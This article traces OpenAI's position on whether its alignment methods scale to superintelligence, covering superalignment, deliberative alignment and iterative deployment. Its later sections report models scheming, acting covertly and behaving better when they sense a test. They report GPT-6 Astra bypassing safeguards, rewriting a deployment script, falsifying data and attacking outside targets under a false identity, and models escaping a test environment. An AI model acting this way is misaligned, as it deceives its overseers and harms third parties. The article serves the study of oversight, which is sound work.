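# OpenAI's stance since 2024 on whether its safety methods will scale to superintelligence

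## OpenAI's superalignment program and its end, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI trains its models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests using methods that depend on people judging the models' output. Researchers disagree about whether those methods will still work on systems whose output people cannot check, and OpenAI's own answer has shifted. In 2023 the company said they would not work and set up a team to find better ones. It disbanded the team ten months later.

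*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and value, including when nobody is checking. *Superintelligence* is AI that is much more capable than the most capable humans in most fields. The main alignment method of 2022 and 2023 was *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated highly. *Scalable oversight* covers methods, often using AI assistants, that let people judge work they could not judge unaided. For example, one model might list the bugs in another model's code so that a programmer knows where to look. A *chain of thought* is the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer or action, which people can inspect in addition to the result.

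People at OpenAI hold different views, so it matters which texts represent the company's position. These include unsigned company posts, research papers, and posts on OpenAI's site by Sam Altman, the chief executive, or Jakub Pachocki, now the chief scientist, whose essays on the subject date from 2026. The plans of 2022 and 2023 carry other researchers' names, but they also count as official because OpenAI published them on its own site as plans for the company. What employees write on personal accounts, or tell a court after leaving, is evidence only about events inside OpenAI. Interviews are harder to classify. In a 2026 interview with *The New Yorker*, as Tech Brew reported, Altman called his own "vibes" a poor match for much of traditional AI safety, which is evidence of his views but doesn't commit OpenAI to a position.

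### The plans of 2022 and early 2023

Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote the earliest of these plans, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). They knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and they thought finding one would be very hard. Their more modest goal was to build a system aligned enough to trust and capable enough to do alignment research faster and better than people, then have it work on the rest of the problem.

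The plan had three parts, each supported by less evidence than the one before. The first was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters preferred InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language model that OpenAI had trained this way, to an ordinary model 100 times its size, and the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used for GPT-3's original training. Even so, the three researchers did not expect RLHF to be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. RLHF works only if people can evaluate the work accurately, and where they cannot, a model may learn to tell them what they want to hear. The second part, using models to help people evaluate, was meant to address this problem. In one experiment, people found 50% more flaws in summaries when a model supplied critical comments. The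 result was encouraging, but summaries are an easy case because a patient reader can always check them against the original text. The third part, using AI to do alignment research, had no results yet because the models of 2022 were not capable enough.

The third part depended on two premises: that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, and that a system with human-level skill in a few relevant fields would be easier to align than a general or superhuman one. The first premise is plainly true of a mathematical proof that a computer can check, but less obviously true of an argument that some training method will keep a future system honest, because a subtle mistake might show only once the system exists. Leike, Schulman and Wu themselves worried that AI assistance could amplify small biases in the assistant, that a sharp jump in capabilities could make the lessons of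 InstructGPT useless, and that the least capable model that could help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use without solving alignment first.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay OpenAI published in February 2023, Altman argued for releasing successively more powerful systems and learning from their use while the stakes were relatively low. Most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, he wrote, so planning in a vacuum was very difficult. He thought gradual release would minimize situations in which humanity has "one shot to get it right". This approach would require new alignment techniques as OpenAI's models grew stronger, and tests to show when the current techniques were failing. Safety progress also had to speed up relative to progress in capabilities. If the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, the company would significantly change its plans for continuous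 release.

A company can learn from gradual release when failures show up in use and everyone survives them. A superintelligence's failures might meet neither condition, and OpenAI's leaders seem to have recognized this. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman, president Greg Brockman and then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote that, with existential risk a possibility, "we can't just be reactive". They called the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe an open research question. They also proposed an international authority with inspection powers and raised the idea of an agreed limit on the annual growth of frontier capabilities.

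### The superalignment team

On July 5, 2023, Leike and Sutskever announced a team to work on that open question. Their argument, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), is short enough to lay out in steps:

1. Current alignment techniques, such as RLHF, rely on people's ability to supervise AI.
2. People will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than they are.
3. So current techniques will not scale to superintelligence.

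The conclusion also requires the premise that good behavior learned on tasks people can judge will not carry over to tasks they cannot. If it did, supervising the easy cases might be enough. Leike and Sutskever were aware of this gap and put generalization on the team's research agenda. They also warned in a footnote that models might stop generalizing favorably or become able to detect and undermine supervision during training.

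The plan had the same basic structure as the 2022 one. The team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of compute and use it to align superintelligence in steps, with each system helping to align a somewhat stronger successor. To align the first such researcher, the team would need a training method that scales to tasks people find hard to evaluate, and automated searches for bad behavior and suspicious internal workings. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

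In 2022 Leike and his co-authors thought they could probably get as far as a useful AI researcher without fundamentally new ideas. In 2023 he and Sutskever called for scientific and technical breakthroughs. The two statements are compatible, since the earlier one concerns the assistant and the later one superintelligence, but the later one is much more pessimistic about the difficulty. Leike and Sutskever still set themselves a four-year deadline, and they defined success as evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community. Leike took questions on the plan and its deadline that same month in the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

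OpenAI backed the announcement with a pledge of "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The pledge covered compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not later purchases. It did not specify how much would be provided each year or who would get it. Leike and Sutskever tied the 20% to the new team's effort in the opening lines, but further down they called the team the company's "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute.

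The team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), tested how well a strong model generalizes from a weaker supervisor's labels. Nobody could yet study people supervising a superhuman model, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human. They trained a model of roughly GPT-2's ability on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. They then measured the share of the performance gap that GPT-4 recovered, (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor), where the ceiling is GPT-4's score after training on correct answers. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as if its labels had all been correct. On language tasks GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap, and nearly 80% once the researchers adjusted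 the training to favor confident answers, even when these contradicted the supervisor's labels. Results were poor on the task closest to real alignment work, predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, and no method worked in every setting. The results may also be better than they would be with a superhuman model. GPT-4's training data already included a great deal of human-level text, whereas a superhuman model's may include no superhuman work, and such a model may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated those of its small supervisor.

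OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a post that accompanied the paper, concluded that RLHF "could scale poorly" to superhuman models without further work. This wording was softer than July's "will not scale" and fit the results. Plain training on weak labels left much of the gap open, but a simple change closed a good part of it in some settings. OpenAI also offered $10 million in grants for outside research on the problem.

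### The dissolution and the dispute over compute

By the time the paper came out in December 2023, the team had lost its most powerful advocate, Sutskever. In November, OpenAI's board had fired Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and then publicly regretted it. Altman returned, but Sutskever never came back to work. He announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his on May 17. According to Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports the company's own account, that it was redistributing the team's work.

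Leike explained his resignation in posts on X, which Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported that day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities, and that the disagreement had reached a breaking point. He wanted far more of OpenAI's effort to go into preparing for the next generations of models, and worried that the company was not on course to be ready for them. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Sutskever, by contrast, said in his farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that is both safe and beneficial.

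Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the 20% of compute it had been promised. It drew on the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budget rounds. Most of these sources said that the problem grew worse after the November crisis, while one said that it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Two years later, four people who had worked on or closely with the team told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of *The New Yorker* that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. Farrow and Marantz also report that when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology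 officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for products that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

Comparing 1% or 2% with 20% overstates the gap somewhat. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or a little at first and most of the compute in the fourth year. On the even schedule, OpenAI would have given the team 5% of its July 2023 compute each year, a smaller share of the company's total as that total grew. The team still seems to have received well under that amount. On the back-loaded schedule, OpenAI had not broken its promise by May 2024, but disbanding the team in the first year makes it unlikely that the company meant to deliver the compute in the fourth.

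A group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge and what steps it was taking to do so, in a letter that Senator Schatz's office published. That summer, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would uphold its promise to put 20% of its computing resources toward safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported. Kwon wrote that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". Altman repeated the position on X on August 1, 2024.

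Kwon was partly right about the text, because in July 2023 OpenAI did expect many teams to contribute. But it pledged the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and it described the safety of current models like ChatGPT as separate, existing work. Safety research in general is a much larger category, and a company could fill it with work it needs to do anyway to sell its products. The reporting covers only one team, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has kept even the broader promise, which depends on spending across all its teams.

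### What OpenAI put in the team's place

Altman and Brockman replied to Leike on X on May 18, 2024 (full text in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*). Their reply can be read as OpenAI's official position because they were speaking for the company about its overall strategy. They wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for the path to AGI and that nobody could imagine every future scenario, so OpenAI needed a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". They pointed to GPT-4, whose safeguards the company had kept improving with what it learned after release. They still considered scalable oversight a hard, unsolved problem, and accepted that meeting OpenAI's safety bar might delay releases.

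Kahn took this as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing models under development. The shift was real, but it came more from ending earlier work than from adopting a new approach. Altman had already argued for a tight feedback loop in February 2023, and OpenAI would do so again at greater length in March 2025. In 2023, however, OpenAI also had a dedicated program for systems that experience with weaker models might not prepare anyone for. The May 2024 reply does not contain the words "superalignment" or "superintelligence". Altman and Brockman did not withdraw the claim that current techniques will not scale, but they did not explain who would now work on the problem or by when it should be solved.

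OpenAI had moved the superalignment researchers into its main research arm. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes argued that this might help, while granting that critics had good reason to be skeptical. Altman had written in 2023 that OpenAI's best safety work came from working with its most capable models. If so, alignment researchers should work closely with the people who build those models. The arrangement depends on those researchers staying, but Fortune (2024) reported that by late August 2024 Schulman, Wu and Collin Burns, the lead author of the weak-to-strong paper, had also left. By then, all three signatories of the 2022 plan and both signatories of the 2023 plan were gone.

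Some of those who left took their objections to Congress and the courts. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate hearing that September that new approaches would be needed for systems that could manipulate their supervisors or hide misbehavior until deployment. He said the team responsible for developing those approaches had lost its leaders after a struggle for resources. He and others who had resigned doubted that OpenAI would be ready in time. Rosie Campbell had worked on a different OpenAI team, which studied the risks of AGI. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified in Elon Musk's 2026 lawsuit against the company that she learned at the end of 2024 that both her team and the superalignment team would close. Her date for the superalignment team conflicts with the reports from May of that year. OpenAI offered members of both teams the chance to find other jobs in the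 company, but Campbell saw no opening for the work she wanted to do and left.

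## Deliberative alignment: training models to reason about written rules, from December 2024

Seven months after disbanding the superalignment team, OpenAI published a training method that addressed part of the team's problem, the reliance on human supervision. *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a post by Melody Guan about a paper she wrote with 14 colleagues, explained how to teach a model a *specification*, the written rules for its behavior. People did not write or rate any of the answers used in training. OpenAI used the method on o1 and its other o-series reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

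Guan and her colleagues traced many safety failures to two features of earlier training. Models had to answer at once, even in hard cases, and had to infer the rules from large sets of labeled examples. In RLHF, the raters may know the rules, but the model learns only which answers they preferred. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model uses written principles to label answers, but training again uses only the labels. *Deliberative alignment* instead trains the model on text that quotes the rules and applies them to a request.

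### From a written rule to a trained model

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, without any safety data. It also needs the specification and a collection of requests sorted by safety category. The training then has four steps:

1. The helpful-only model receives a request along with the rules for that category, and writes a chain of thought and an answer.
2. A judge model, which also has the rules, scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the best ones.
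3. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on what is left: the request, the reasoning and the answer. The model now has to produce reasoning that cites the rules without having them in front of it, so it learns their content.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model answers more requests, the judge scores the answers against the rules, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

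OpenAI's published example is a request in ROT13, a code that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The decoded message asks how to take payments for a porn site so that the police cannot trace the owner. An instruction in plain English tells the model to complete the request without printing the decoded message. In training, a request like this would come with the rules on illicit behavior. In one attempt, the model might treat it as a puzzle, decode it and list payment methods. In another, it might note that the user wants to evade the police, cite the rule against facilitating wrongdoing and refuse. The judge would score the refusal higher, and OpenAI would fine-tune the model on it with the rules removed. OpenAI would then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for handling other disguised requests correctly. In the published transcript, o1, which has completed this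 training, decodes the message, recalls the policy, works out that the user is trying to trick it and refuses in one sentence.

*Deliberative alignment*, an explainer from BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, says the judge reads the chain of thought when it filters examples but not during reinforcement learning. If the judge penalized bad reasoning, the model might learn to leave it out of the chain of thought and still act on it. Withholding the chain of thought from the judge only partly prevents this, because fine-tuning has already taught the model to imitate reasoning that the judge approved. A model could learn to write paragraphs about policy that have little to do with how it reaches its answer, and BlueDot lists such unfaithful reasoning among the method's limitations.

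### Who writes the rules and who judges

Guan and her colleagues argue that their method can scale because a model generates the training data. As models improve, fewer people are qualified to label their answers, so the researchers reserve human expertise for evaluation. This removes the need for human labels in training, but whether the method could align a superintelligence depends on who writes the rules, who judges compliance, and whether the training carries over to situations it did not cover.

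People write the rules, and OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the March 2025 statement that made "methods that scale" a company principle, keeps people in that role. It also concedes that rules cannot capture all human values. This may be manageable for a chatbot, since a content policy can list most kinds of dangerous request. An agent that acts in the world will more often face choices the rules do not settle. A reader commenting on a blog post about the method asked what a model should do when an action has a small chance of breaking a rule, or when every available option breaks one. Writing rules for a superintelligence would be harder still, because people could not foresee many of the actions the rules must cover.

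Training can also reward behavior that a written rule discourages. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, discourages flattery. OpenAI attributed the change partly to an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GPT-4o is not an o-series model, so this was not a failure of deliberative alignment, but a model trained with that method could also receive conflicting rewards.

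A model judges compliance with the rules, which works well when it only has to compare a short reply with a rule. To find a breach hidden in a superintelligence's research or plans, the judge might need to understand the work about as well as the system that produced it. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, thezvi objects that the AI in effect judges its own outputs, so training could entrench any mistake in the starting model or the rules. People check the results afterwards, but they catch only the problems they can recognize. He considers the method excellent for teaching a model which rules to follow, but would be frightened to see it become the main alignment strategy. If a model is not already trying to do what its developers want, he argues, better reasoning only helps it do the wrong thing.

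Guan and her colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem. o1's results made them optimistic that alignment was keeping up with capabilities, but they warned that this trend "may not persist indefinitely". More sophisticated models might develop goals their developers did not intend, or seek resources and self-preservation to achieve the goals they were given. The Chinese-language post *LLMs之o3* reproduces this discussion.

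### Evidence from o1 and from open models

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on two tests, StrongREJECT and XSTest. StrongREJECT pairs harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on StrongREJECT but fail XSTest. o1 improved on both, and it reached the ceiling on many of OpenAI's hardest safety tests.

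The comparison with GPT-4o does not isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, because other differences between the models also make o1 better at reasoning. Experiments that removed parts of the training isolate it better, and Guan and her colleagues concluded from them that fine-tuning on the reasoning gives the model a strong starting point, which reinforcement learning then refines. The jailbreaks were also relatively easy for o1 to resist. As thezvi pointed out, people had designed them against models that do not reason about policy, so new attacks aimed at o1's reasoning might work better.

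OpenAI also reported that the method generalized strongly to safety scenarios unlike those in training. Later work on smaller models suggests that such generalization is not automatic. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* describes a project that applied a similar method to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using about 1,000 training examples. To make the model safe across languages, the project had to translate the reasoning in the examples as well as the requests. A larger model might not have needed the translated reasoning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) used stronger reasoning models as teachers to write training examples for weaker ones. Larger teachers handled the training requests more safely, which fits OpenAI's view that the method improves with capability, but the weaker models could still keep unsafe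 behavior from before the training. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, by Jin, Wu and colleagues, extends the method by adding worked cases to the rules.

The most direct evidence that reasoning itself can make a model safer comes from varying how much the model reasons. In thezvi's reading of the results, o1 did somewhat better on OpenAI's safety tests when it used more computation to reason. The scale is logarithmic, so each further gain required a multiple of the computation. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a follow-up from OpenAI, varied both the model's reasoning time and the attacker's resources, such as the length of a malicious prompt or the number of attempts. The tasks included answering arithmetic questions with a hostile message inserted and browsing a malicious website as an agent.

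In all these tests, an outsider is trying to trick the model, and the people who built the test already know the right response. Extra reasoning gives the model time to see through the trick and find the relevant rule. The tests do not cover a model whose work is too difficult for the judge to follow, or a model with goals of its own, which might use the extra reasoning to look for a way around the rules.

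Even the simpler claim that thinking helps a model decide what to refuse does not always hold. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would eventually refuse, using its internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier scored between 0.84 and 0.95 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also cut the reasoning short at various points and sampled new continuations, which rarely changed the outcome when the cut came after the first fifth of the reasoning. About 74% of the passages that looked like deliberation, where the text swung between refusing and complying, came when the outcome was already nearly fixed.

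Deciding early is not a fault in itself, since many requests are plainly harmful or plainly fine. It is more troubling that between 70% and 97% of requests got the same decision when the reasoning was switched off, and that reasoning made no model better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. These models are much smaller than OpenAI's best, and the result does not show whether training on rule-based reasoning had already made them safer before they wrote any reasoning. But it does weaken the case for assuming that a decision depended on the chain of thought because the chain of thought looks sensible.

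### Training models not to scheme

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, used deliberative alignment to address *scheming*, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Scheming is closer to the problems that worried the superalignment team than refusing harmful requests, which tests whether a model applies a rule to someone else's bad intentions. The study, described in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), measured *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to the task. For example, a model that fails at a task acts covertly if it hides the failure, but not if it admits it.

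The researchers wrote a short specification and trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about it before acting. The specification forbids covert actions and strategic deception, requires the model to report breaches, and rules out justifications such as the greater good. When the model is unsure whether something counts as a breach, it must assume that it does. If it cannot comply, it must refuse and alert people. These rules resolve the blog reader's question about uncertain cases in favor of caution, but an agent that stopped at every doubt might not be much use in ordinary work.

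To see whether the training carried over, the team tested the models in more than 180 environments, grouped into 26 evaluations. Different researchers had built these independently of the training environments, with different methods and for different uses. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This roughly thirtyfold reduction in situations the training had not covered is the best evidence for the method. A few serious failures remained. On a separate set of conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, deception fell much less, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured the two results differently and cautions against comparing them directly, but it did not fully understand why the improvement was smaller.

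One explanation is that the models could tell when they were being tested. When the researchers edited the chain of thought, covert actions became more common if they removed remarks about being evaluated and rarer if they inserted them. Anti-scheming training had also made the models more likely to recognize a test, so some of the fall to 0.4% may have occurred only because the models behaved better when they thought they were being observed. This is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because deception also fell by more than half in the more realistic conversations. But the 0.4% figure cannot be used to estimate how often the model would act covertly in real use.

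The models in this study also had no particular reason to resist the training. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, called this the easy, non-adversarial case. Earlier work on "sleeper agents" had tested the harder case, in which researchers tell a model to resist the training and give it the means to do so. A superintelligence with its own goals would be nearer to the harder case. OpenAI wrote that many faults in machine learning fade as models improve, but that stronger models should be better at scheming, and that a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from the outside as one that has learned to hide it.

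### When models recognize tests

By 2026 evaluators were treating models' awareness of being tested as a routine problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested, and whether it can tell evaluations from real use when asked. The first measure can miss a great deal of this awareness. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) studied a model made to behave differently depending on oversight. On one outside benchmark, that model mentioned being evaluated in at most 1% of episodes, compared with 6% to 23% for the models without this behavior.

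The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model that September, reports the fullest recent test of OpenAI's approach. OpenAI taught Astra the Model Spec through many varied examples of how its principles apply. It also changed the pre-training data and the grading in reinforcement learning, so the improvements in Astra's behavior cannot all be due to reasoning about rules.

Those improvements were large. OpenAI built two of its evaluations after it finished training Astra. In one, a second model has just blocked an action as unsafe. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In the other, the obstacle is a warning such as an access error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, which is much better but still not reliable. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged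 serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, Astra rewrote a deployment script to get past a safeguard after a user asked for an emergency change.

Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the suspicion stated in its reasoning does not explain the difference, though unstated suspicion might. Apollo, which tested Astra for three days, saw awareness of evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in only 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way, given Astra's awareness of evaluation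 and the short testing period. Astra's chain of thought was also less revealing than its predecessors', and Transformer, a news site covering AI, called the combination worrying.

The AI Security Institute's results are the most direct evidence on whether training on rules covers situations the rules leave out. The institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, in some cases by contributing malicious code to an open-source project under a false identity. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Without the explicit rule, Astra often failed to infer a limit that most people would consider obvious. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in 2026 that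 training against a specification can be brittle.

Reasoning about the limits of its task did not reliably keep Astra within them. In a subset of runs chosen as likely to go out of bounds, it considered the task's scope every time but often attacked anyway. It frequently asked for permission, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. It also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute is running more experiments to find out how much this affected its behavior.

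## The 2025 case for learning through deployment, and its critics

In 2025 OpenAI set out a general argument for what it calls *iterative deployment*, the approach Altman and Brockman had defended after the superalignment team closed. The company releases successively stronger systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safe. Altman had recommended this in 2023, but in 2025 OpenAI added a theory of how AI progresses, which was meant to explain why release makes AI safer.

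### Altman's essays and OpenAI's two statements

In *Reflections*, published in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI and was beginning to aim for superintelligence. He still thought the best way to make an AI system safe was to release it gradually, so that society could adapt and the company could learn from experience. He did not express similar confidence that OpenAI knew how to align a superintelligence.

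In June, Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* suggested first solving alignment, which he defined as a robust guarantee that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. This fits the January essay if OpenAI learns to align AI by releasing weaker systems and holds superintelligence back until it has the guarantee, but Altman did not explain how experience with weaker systems could provide that guarantee. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi complained that the alignment plan amounted to "solve alignment".

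OpenAI had given a fuller answer in its March 2025 statement. OpenAI wrote that it used to picture AGI arriving at a single moment, when AI would go from toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers could only rehearse for the moment by treating weak systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, each of which teaches developers about the next. Five principles followed:

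- *Embracing uncertainty*: learn about safety from experiments and real use, and not from theory alone.
- *Defense in depth*: stack several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.
- *Methods that scale*: look for safety methods that improve as models become more capable.
- *Human control*: let people decide how AI may behave, and keep the means to intervene and shut systems down.
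- *Community effort*: share safety research, fund outside work and support government expertise.

The principle about methods that scale comes closest to the superalignment team's problem. OpenAI's examples were AI-written critiques that help people notice flaws, GPT-4's role in writing and applying content policy, and o1's reasoning about its own rules. OpenAI hoped that future AI would make it practical to use formal verification on a large scale, which means proving mathematically that a system has some property. It was also exploring ways to improve alignment by using compute, for example by keeping the model that grades answers strong enough relative to the model in training.

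The statement's most important admission was that OpenAI's belief that greater intelligence could help align superintelligence was "not yet proven". OpenAI intended to test this hypothesis, which replaced its earlier prediction of failure, and said new evidence might change its approach. Its existing examples all involve work that people can still check, so they do not refute Leike and Sutskever's 2023 argument about work that people cannot check.

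OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) set a limit on learning through deployment. OpenAI called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and wrote that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to "robustly align and control" them, which would take more technical work. Under this rule, a company could not release a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe. OpenAI also raised the possibility of slowing the whole field as it approached *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces its successors.

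OpenAI did not specify what evidence would count as robust alignment, and the rule covers deployment but not training or testing. Leaving out testing matters because, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026 and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

### Three premises

For iterative deployment to lead safely all the way to superintelligence, three things have to be true:

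1. Capabilities grow in steps small enough that each system is a good guide to the next.
2. Safety lessons from one system carry over to its successor.
3. When a system fails, people notice, and they can still correct it and repair the damage.

OpenAI qualified parts of this argument and did not present it in this form. But unless all three premises hold, a good safety record with weaker systems would give limited assurance about a superintelligence.

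### Whether the steps are small enough

There is good evidence that progress has been gradual. In November OpenAI wrote that, over a few years, AI had gone from doing software tasks that take a person seconds to doing tasks that take more than an hour. Altman described progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He asked readers to compare how strange the AI of 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how the five years in between had felt.

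thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, agreed that AI would not go straight from useless to self-improving. His concern was "phase changes" between models, after which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threats. He counted GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and the research agent Deep Research as plausible past cases. OpenAI's March statement partly supports him, since it calls chain-of-thought models a new paradigm. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes a more practical objection from Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He said that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ a great deal from their predecessors.

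A company can make the steps smaller by limiting who gets each model. Nolan noted that OpenAI's post did not mention "staged deployment", in which a developer widens access in stages and evaluates the model at each one. OpenAI did describe something similar in the post, writing that if a future model's risks became unacceptable, it might restrict the model to trusted users or constrained environments, or release only tools the AI had developed. thezvi also thought a developer could responsibly move faster with closed releases, because it would have better options if something went wrong.

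Limiting access does not help much if the underlying research speeds up. Altman raised the possibility of AI doing a decade's research in a year, or even in a month. If OpenAI needed six months to learn what it could from a release, the first rate would put five years' worth of research at the old pace between that release and the next system, and the second would put 60 years' worth. Even a perfectly smooth curve could leave too little time to learn from each point on it. OpenAI would then need to slow development as well as release, so its November suggestion of a slowdown addresses the problem better than Altman's smooth curve does. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (September 2026) predicted that the next few years would probably bring capability jumps at least as large as those of the previous three.

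### Whether the lessons carry over

OpenAI itself doubted the strong form of this premise. In March it warned against assuming that current training produces "alignment by default", because insights from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Such insights are enough to guide the next experiment, but they are much weaker support for releasing a system whose first serious failure could be catastrophic.

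According to thezvi, much of today's alignment work consists of having the model figure out what its developers meant, which smarter models do better. He called deliberative alignment the perfect example and expected it to keep improving in the short term. But he predicted disaster if a far more intelligent system applied a fixed set of rules to situations its developers didn't have in mind, even if it tried to follow the spirit of the rules. He also doubted that a chain of systems, each aligning a stronger one, could improve people's understanding of what they want. He compared the process to making a copy of a copy. The superalignment team's weak-to-strong experiments address this only partly, because their results were poor on human preferences, the task most relevant to his worry.

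Trager objected that OpenAI seemed to be moving away from theory, and argued that it made sense to use every available tool. This somewhat overstates what OpenAI wrote. It said it learns from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". The case for relying heavily on experience is also stronger than Trager allowed. Pachocki pointed out that progress on alignment has usually been intertwined with general AI progress. RLHF was key to training the early AI assistants, and OpenAI could not monitor chains of thought until it had models that reasoned in them. Someone working only from theory in 2020 would have had trouble developing either method.

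Pachocki also reported that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, partly because newer models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and at reasoning without writing anything down. OpenAI had gained this monitoring, one of its most useful safety tools, by building stronger systems, but two years after o1 further progress was making it less reliable. OpenAI had warned of this kind of change when it called earlier insights useful but not definitive.

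### Whether people can notice failures and recover

Defenders of gradual release argue that if AI improves gradually, no single release has to be perfectly aligned. They point to chatbots such as Microsoft's Bing, whose "Sydney" persona behaved erratically in public. Its developers saw the problem and could fix it, and other companies could avoid repeating it.

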